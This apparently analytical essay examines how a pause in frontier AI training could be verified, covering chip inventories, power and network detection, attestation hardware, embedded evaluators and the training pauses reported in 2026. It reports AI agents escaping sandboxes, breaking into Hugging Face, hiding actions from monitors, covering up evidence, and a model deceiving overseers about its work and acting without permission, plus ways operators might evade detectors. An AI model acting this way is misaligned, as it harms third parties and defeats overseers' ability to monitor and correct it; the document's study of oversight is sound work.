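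Public information falls far short of a full inventory of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Epoch concentrated on sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so the other 17 million or so chips are not necessarily hidden. A government could compile a fuller inventory by demanding sales records from chipmakers and suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment.

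Satellites can distinguish a data centre from other large buildings mainly by its cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is still mostly detectable. Smaller sites are harder to detect, and below some size detection becomes infeasible. Even the number of openly labelled data centres is uncertain. One estimate puts the number above 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325.

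A hidden computing site matters more the longer a pause lasts. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a site with 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would complete only about 15% of a training run that size during a six-week pause, but it could complete several such runs if the pause lasted several years.

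Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many smaller clusters, which makes satellite images and inspections less useful. Whistleblower programmes and records that track each chip from owner to owner should still work, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

A secret training run needs people as well as chips, and any of those people could report it. If 200 employees knew about the run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is 87%. The true chance could be much lower, because colleagues share loyalties and confidentiality agreements, and many own stock in the company. Larger rewards or better legal protection for whistleblowers would raise it. Inspectors must also be able to follow up a report, since an employee can be mistaken about what a computing cluster is doing.

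### Measuring power and network traffic

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data, exchange results and update the model's parameters. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do other work, does not update the parameters, so the chips draw electricity in a different pattern.

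In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used a sensor outside a single Nvidia H200 chip to record 930 five-second samples of its power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on the recordings distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The parameter update made training especially easy to recognise. Gargiulo says an observer can take these measurements without the operator's cooperation, but someone has to get into the data centre to attach the sensor.

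Chips already report their power and memory use, which can be collected with less overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a detector on more than 100 hours of these readings, including some from 59 training jobs disguised as something else. By comparison, a method that identifies inference from more detailed counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% in overhead, which would be far too much for continuous use.

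These readings are much less accurate when an operator disguises its workloads. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites a result in which readings taken once a second were 98.2% accurate, but only 43% to 87% accurate when the operator disguised the hardest workloads. An operator could also falsify what its own machines report, which is the main argument for an external sensor.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most promising result so far. Its detector learns what permitted work looks like in a chip's electric current and raises an alarm at anything else, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise every kind of cheating. Kimpson recorded a chip's current for 23.4 hours and treated inference and idle time as permitted. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of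 three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. This may be manageable, because a large run occupies thousands of chips at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds and the alarms were independent, only about three chips would be giving one at any moment, and a run on 1,000 chips would be obvious. But the alarms may not be independent. If a company introduced a new kind of permitted work the detector had never recorded, thousands of chips could set off false alarms at the same time.

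The detector also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would soon notice the problem. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves.

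A three-second delay is negligible compared with the months-long lags that matter in the repeated games described earlier. Rivals would wait much longer than three seconds for inspectors to investigate an alarm, rule out a fault and agree on what had happened.

Fitting a sensor to every chip would be a large job, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* considers a single meter for the whole site. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and communication, which uses less power, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a regular pulse. The paper tests the idea only on a mathematical model of a data centre and its meter, so the method is still some way from a working system.

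Inspectors could also check network traffic, because chips training one model have to exchange large amounts of data. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, which would take almost 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If inspectors knew that only slow connections joined two groups of chips, they could be fairly confident that the groups were not training a model together by the usual methods. They could be less confident if the company might be using methods that spread training across many clusters, since these reduce how much data the clusters have to exchange.

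*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and capture all traffic, delaying it as little as possible. It would not directly stop anyone from training a secret model, but it would make the results hard to take out unnoticed. Checking the captured traffic would require repeating the declared work on a separate computing cluster, which the paper does not design.

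### Re-running records and trusting chips

A developer can use records to support a claim that its chips were doing permitted work, and inspectors can check those records by repeating a small part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to do this for customers who pay a company to finetune or run a model they cannot inspect. The company divides the work into blocks and saves the state of the computation at the start and end of each. It also publishes a hash of each record, a short code that will no longer match the record if anyone alters it.

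To check a block, the customer starts from the saved opening state, repeats the computation and compares the result with the saved closing state. The hash shows whether the company has changed the record since publishing it. The repeated result will rarely match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the two must agree within a tolerance τ:

‖repeated result − recorded result‖ / ‖recorded result‖ ≤ τ.

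Customers can check blocks in parallel, without repeating the whole run. The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as in Shavit's chip inspections. If 5% of the blocks are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Checking a company's records can establish that it did the work it recorded, but the company could record its permitted work accurately and leave out a secret run. Inspectors would also have to know how much computing the chips had done in total. Under the earlier assumption, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If verified records account for 95% of that, about 5 × 10²³ operations remain unexplained, which is too little for a frontier pretraining run but enough for several useful experiments.

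With hardware attestation, the chips would report this total themselves. A secure processor attached to each chip would hold a secret key that the owner could not read. The processor would count the chip's operations or identify the program running on it, then sign a report with the key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the report came from that processor and that nobody had changed it.

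*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes installing such devices, called FlexHEGs, in the data centres that train the most powerful models. The devices could confirm that a model stayed below an agreed size or achieved the required scores on safety tests. They could also be used in government and military projects, where inspectors would probably have the least access. But they would provide no information about data centres where they weren't installed, and the paper warns that governments might secretly continue a race there.

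As a partial remedy, the paper suggests checking whether every publicly available model matches a verified training run. If they all did, a large secret run would be unlikely. This would be weak evidence for the kind of pause that companies now discuss, because the check would miss models that have not been released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and was using them internally without having released them.

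FlexHEG is also still at an early design stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Even a finished design would take years to reach most data centres, unless owners could add the devices to the millions of chips they already have. Power sensors are closer to use because researchers have tested them on real chips, but no one has yet shown that they work across a frontier developer's data centres.

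### Small experiments and inference-heavy training

Companies can more easily prove that they have stopped all training than that they have stopped only large runs. Anthropic's delay allows smaller-scale research, so a detector that responded to any training would go off constantly. Inspectors would instead have to add up the operations in each job and work out whether several small jobs belonged to one larger project.

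Small experiments also leave much less evidence. A run of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, would take 1,000 H100s about three days. The chips, with cooling and other equipment, would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which is far too little to stand out in a satellite image. But companies can use such experiments to improve a later large run, so any rule that allowed them would rely on people to judge the purpose of each one.

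Reinforcement learning is difficult to detect for a different reason. During this training, the model makes many attempts at a task, and these attempts are inference, which can take up most of the computing. A power sensor would therefore record long stretches that resemble ordinary customer use, with relatively few of the model updates that distinguish training from inference.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the difference between training and inference may eventually stop being a reliable basis for rules. Models are gaining more from computing power used while they answer, finetuning is becoming more powerful, and nobody has yet produced a comprehensive scheme for governing inference. A pause limited to pretraining avoids much of this difficulty, but only because it leaves later training unrestricted.

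Outsiders cannot tell from power measurements whether a company is using a model in its own research, because a chip running the model draws much the same power whether the model is fixing a customer's code or designing the next one. Only people who can read internal logs and talk to staff can check Anthropic's promise to go 14 days without using a new frontier model for such research.

### What embedded evaluators got

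OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's September commitment to admit embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published also in September by the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended starting at once with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns.

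Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

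The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. An evaluator does not need these details to confirm that a pretraining run has not started. They would matter more under coordinated pausing, because someone would have to judge whether one company's model is similar to another's.

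Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. These terms are better than Reuters's reporting had suggested days earlier. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

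Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but thinks neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. He thinks the main reason is that even well-meaning companies want to protect their intellectual property.

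Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and will have to leave some unread. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in calling for more auditing. His objection is reasonable for a general review of a large company, but confirming that one planned training run has not begun is a much smaller task.

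### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's 11-week review of Anthropic, the most thorough outside examination of a frontier developer so far, took place under older terms. It found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

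METR's reviewers saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, records of how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and internal documents about research the agents had done on their own. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. METR's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive.

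A verifier would need much of this information during a pause. Measures of training compute could show whether a large run had taken place, and records of spending on agents could show whether AI-driven research had slowed. The review also revealed a steady acceleration that became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's releases, because the public models alone gave little sign of it.

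Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence under its right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

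McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the redacted details would help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a strong argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a government. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

The redactions would be less of a problem for verifying a pause, because METR could report that Anthropic had started no training run above a certain size without explaining how Anthropic trains its models. Rivals would still have to trust METR, but only about a fairly simple fact.

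### Testing safeguards and investigating incidents

Outsiders have already tested some safeguards by attacking them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* describes a similar three-week test at OpenAI, published on 22 October, in which one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, also found several new weaknesses. Both companies deserve credit for allowing these tests, which found problems their own checks had missed. Such tests can prove that a safeguard fails, but a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers lacked the skill or time to find a weakness.

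Reviewers can also examine a company's argument for its safety. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but judged the evidence inadequate. The survey of Anthropic's staff was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because of later evidence, including its own tests.

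METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But the two disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which METR found plausible. If crossing it had required Anthropic to stop, someone would have had to settle that disagreement within days. METR published its review almost four months after 15 July.

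An inquiry after an incident can show how a safeguard failed. METR examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face, and published its report on 26 August. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra says the aim was to publish enough evidence for careful readers to interpret it for themselves. METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Because the inquiry began only after other companies had suffered the intrusion, it could help prevent only later ones.

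Investigators depend on records, and AI agents may tamper with them. In October METR warned that agents were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record agents' actions as critical security systems. An evaluator checking whether a model had done forbidden research could miss the evidence if the model could edit its own logs.

Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification is premature, because companies make safety claims too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of checking existing claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would benefit if companies adopted its framework. Both approaches could be useful, but a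 pause needs specific claims like those Apollo wants, because a company can't show it has kept a vague promise. Outsiders could check a claim such as "no pretraining run above 10²⁶ operations before 15 January", but not one such as "our safeguards are sufficient".

### Independence and bank examiners

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months in 2026, so it should not need money from any one developer.

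Outside evaluators need a company's permission to check it. CNA reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that is too critical may not get access again, and this could influence its work even if nobody mentions it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually candid about the compromises in one pilot. METR offered companies a "silent exit", challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. But a joint pause would require comparing companies, and a company that could withdraw silently could leave the pause without its rivals knowing.

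Before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and disclose any limits on evaluators' access. Private interviews would also help whistleblowers, who could speak to an evaluator during an ordinary review without making a formal complaint.

Companies have legitimate secrets, and an evaluator that works with several of them becomes an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. According to Clubic, the METR team inside Anthropic does not share its work with other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but would make it harder for METR to compare companies' compliance.

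Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Banks, like AI companies, know more about their own risks than outsiders can. But a bank examiner works for a public authority that has a legal right to enter, see records and order changes, and the bank cannot pick a different examiner or end the arrangement. METR works at Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic offered, and it can publish its concerns but cannot order the company to do anything. Krell adds that large banks have teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of practice.

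Who pays the evaluators probably matters less than this difference in power. Some American bank supervisors are funded by fees from the banks they examine, but they can stay independent because the banks must pay and cannot dismiss them. If a law of the kind Amodei wants let a regulator appoint the evaluators, companies could pay for the work without choosing who did it.

### What someone could verify today

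Embedded evaluators could probably confirm today that a company has no large training run under way in the data centres it declares. They would need its computing schedules, its spending records and private interviews with the staff who run the clusters. METR has already seen measures of training compute at Anthropic, so this would extend existing practice and require no new hardware. The check would work best at a broadly honest company. A company determined to deceive its evaluators could keep a project out of the records they saw, though it would also have to keep the project's staff quiet.

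Rivals and the public would receive this confirmation second-hand. American competitors might accept it if the same evaluator, or several working to the same rules, had equal access to all of them. METR has staff inside Anthropic, but its published work inside OpenAI is a three-week test of one monitoring system. Other frontier developers would have to give evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic does before a company could rely on evaluators to tell it whether all its rivals had stopped.

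Governments are best placed to look for undeclared data centres. They have satellites and could compel chipmakers to hand over sales records. Together these would probably be enough to find a very large site in their own territory or an ally's. In a rival country they would have to rely more on satellites and intelligence. No one can yet rule out smaller sites, and the longer a pause lasts, the more those sites can accomplish.

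The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American non-profit's word that American companies had stopped, and the American government would have the same doubts about a Chinese evaluator. Physical measurements and jointly supervised inspections would matter much more to both governments, but these methods still depend on prototypes. Power sensors might be ready first because they do not require new chips, though both governments would have to let foreign inspectors install them.

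An evaluator with complete logs could find blatant use of a new model for research, and might notice if a company's spending on research agents did not fall. Nobody can reliably verify that a model is doing only safety research, because companies have not agreed where safety research ends and capability research begins. It is even harder to verify that safeguards are adequate. Outside testers can show a company, and through it a regulator, that a particular safeguard fails, but they cannot yet assure anyone that a frontier model's safeguards are sufficient. If a pause is meant to last until safeguards are "adequate", someone will therefore have to judge when that is.

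## What happened when companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work at least seven times in 2026. They had no agreement to do so, and outsiders could check very little of what they did. These cases are still the best evidence available on what a company loses by pausing when its rivals do not. In the table, a dash marks a term that published accounts do not specify.

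| Company and date | Stopped | Continued | Trigger | Length | Who could confirm it | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Claude Mythos | Access for selected partners from April | Safety concerns | About four months | The public, from April | — |
| OpenAI, by July | Internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods | — | Unwanted behaviour during internal use | — | OpenAI | New tests and stronger safeguards |
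| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run; many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's possible cyber abilities | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI | Tighter isolation and monitoring; more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models, in higher-risk environments | — | Incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Anthropic | — |
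| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Work on other models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | OpenAI | Repairs after OpenAI attacked its own defences |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train the same base model further | Deception and overreach in internal tests | Cancelled | The public, for the missing release; OpenAI, for the tests | — |
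| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research; product releases | Company decision, with no incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and possibly METR's embedded evaluators | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI later explained that it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but that the agents exploited weaknesses in its research systems to get both. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July ran on one of these models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its inquiry,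 METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service it used for training and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart.

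On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It was responding to the attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

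OpenAI also made much smaller pauses part of its routine. Its monitoring system now pages staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company had already made a similar limited pause with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It withdrew access after the model behaved in ways the company's tests had missed, then wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. Nobody outside the company had been harmed. Such pauses are probably minor enough for a developer to make without waiting for its rivals.

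Anthropic's summer pause shows how hard it is for AI companies to know what their competitors are doing. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

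A pause of several weeks between late July and the end of August probably included 14 August. Anthropic's two statements may be compatible, because it stopped only some training, but a rival that relied on the earlier statement would have concluded that Anthropic was not slowing down. For part of August, the two companies had apparently both stopped some reinforcement learning without agreeing to do so.

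### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

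OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A competitor that had paused in response and relied on public announcements would have stayed paused for those three weeks. Outsiders also had not confirmed that OpenAI's wider defences were sound. METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

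During this pause OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and reports that Altman described the cancellation as a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users.

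Given Altman's explanation, the cancellation is weak evidence of how much a company loses by being cautious. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so a company with no interest in safety might also have withheld it. OpenAI said the model was not one of those it had paused. It hoped to train later versions from the same base model, so it kept much of its investment.

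### Anthropic's two longer delays

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but gave access only to selected partners. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. This is the most specific claim either company has made about losing technical lead. But some observers doubted at the time that Anthropic had enough computing power to offer such a large model widely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. If they were right, some of the delay would have happened anyway.

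Anthropic's pretraining delay, which began in November, is the clearest case of a company choosing to slow down. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

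Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. Meanwhile, the company kept shipping products. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on their later training anyway. This would fit the Indian Express's report that Anthropic had finished three models by October but not released them. If so, the delay might have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks.

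There are some reasons to believe Anthropic really did delay something. It disclosed the decision in its share prospectus on 26 October, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a sham. METR's embedded evaluators could also check whether a large run had started, though they would need Anthropic's earlier schedules to work out how long the delay was.

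### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figure. The available cost estimates are mostly for investigating incidents and improving security. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

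Losing engineers' time may have mattered more. Brockman said OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April. These people stayed with their employers, so the figures are evidence of slower product work, not of staff leaving for rivals.

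A complete halt would also leave a company paying for computing power it could not use. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the promised capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments while it delays pretraining, so its loss should be far smaller. A company that had also agreed to stop those activities would have much less use for the chips.

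#### Revenue and customers

A long pause could be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors that new models drive customers' usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

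Such warnings are weaker evidence than the sales figures because companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's warning shows that the company thinks it could be penalized for caution, but the warning does not measure any penalty.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which included its August pause, down from 145% in the second. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several unpopular models, concerns about how long one model's data was retained, and strong competition from Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Given these other explanations, pausing some training for several weeks probably doesn't account for much of the slowdown.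 Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic did worse that quarter than OpenAI, which had paused too.

Customers were moving to open models in the same months. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Price is a likelier reason than the pauses, since some of these models cost at most half as much as Anthropic's. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent on Vercel.

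The third-quarter figures could not have included the whole cost. When a company delays training, it starts losing sales only when the resulting model would have been ready. Anthropic's November delay will probably not affect its revenue until 2027, and even then outsiders will have to guess when the model would otherwise have gone on sale.

#### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay drew wide attention to the delay, and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. The company had sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so the one-day rise added roughly $260 billion to its value. Taken alone, the rise might suggest that investors reward caution.

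But Anthropic had already described the delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier. MSCI was also adding the company to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). Investors may have been reacting to Amodei's proposed legislation too, since large companies can afford its requirements more easily than small ones.

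Index buying may not explain the rise either. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares had already fallen below their initial price and recovered within days of their debut. One day's movement in such a volatile stock cannot show how investors value a six-week delay, but the rise makes it unlikely that they regarded one as a disaster.

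### Whether rivals followed

In August, OpenAI's Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (post reproduced in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*). In September, he said that pacing would be well worth its cost and that American competitive pressure should not justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

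Some of OpenAI's rivals sped up or carried on. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies the following week. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first.

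These releases show that rivals did not stop, but are poor evidence that they exploited the pauses. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, too soon for the pause to have prompted the launch. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic then had a clear edge among the most capable models. OpenAI's larger setback that month was the failure of GPT-6.1 Astra in testing, which would have left it without a new model in October even if it had not paused.

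Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next Opus or Mythos-level model until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic, which had never agreed to this, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mowshowitz had allowed for exceptions, but the leading company evidently did not treat a competitor's difficulties as a reason to stop releasing models. The Washington Post made a similar point about both companies, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

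OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, but public reports up to early December show no similar pause by Google or SpaceXAI. Google was, however, planning a joint standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic for early 2027. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay is a further sign that companies will sometimes hold back a model even when no other company has promised to do the same.

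### Why a longer pause could cost more

The known halts to training lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and Anthropic's delay was due to last at least six weeks. After six weeks, Anthropic would still have been selling frontier models about two months old. After a year without new models, everything it sold would be more than six months old, and models newer than that brought in over 80% of its recent revenue. Lost revenue could therefore grow much faster than the length of the pause, especially if rivals kept releasing models.

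No company tested a complete pause. OpenAI and Anthropic kept earning revenue from customers and continued their research, using part of the time to prepare for the next model. An agreement strict enough to prevent that preparation would cost its members more than these pauses cost OpenAI and Anthropic.

Incidents forced most of the training pauses, so it is hard to tell how much the pauses themselves set companies back. OpenAI could not have carried on as before in July, because agents had compromised the systems it used for training. Poor security caused some of the delay, and OpenAI would have lost that time whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's November delay does not have this problem, but the company controls most of the evidence about it.

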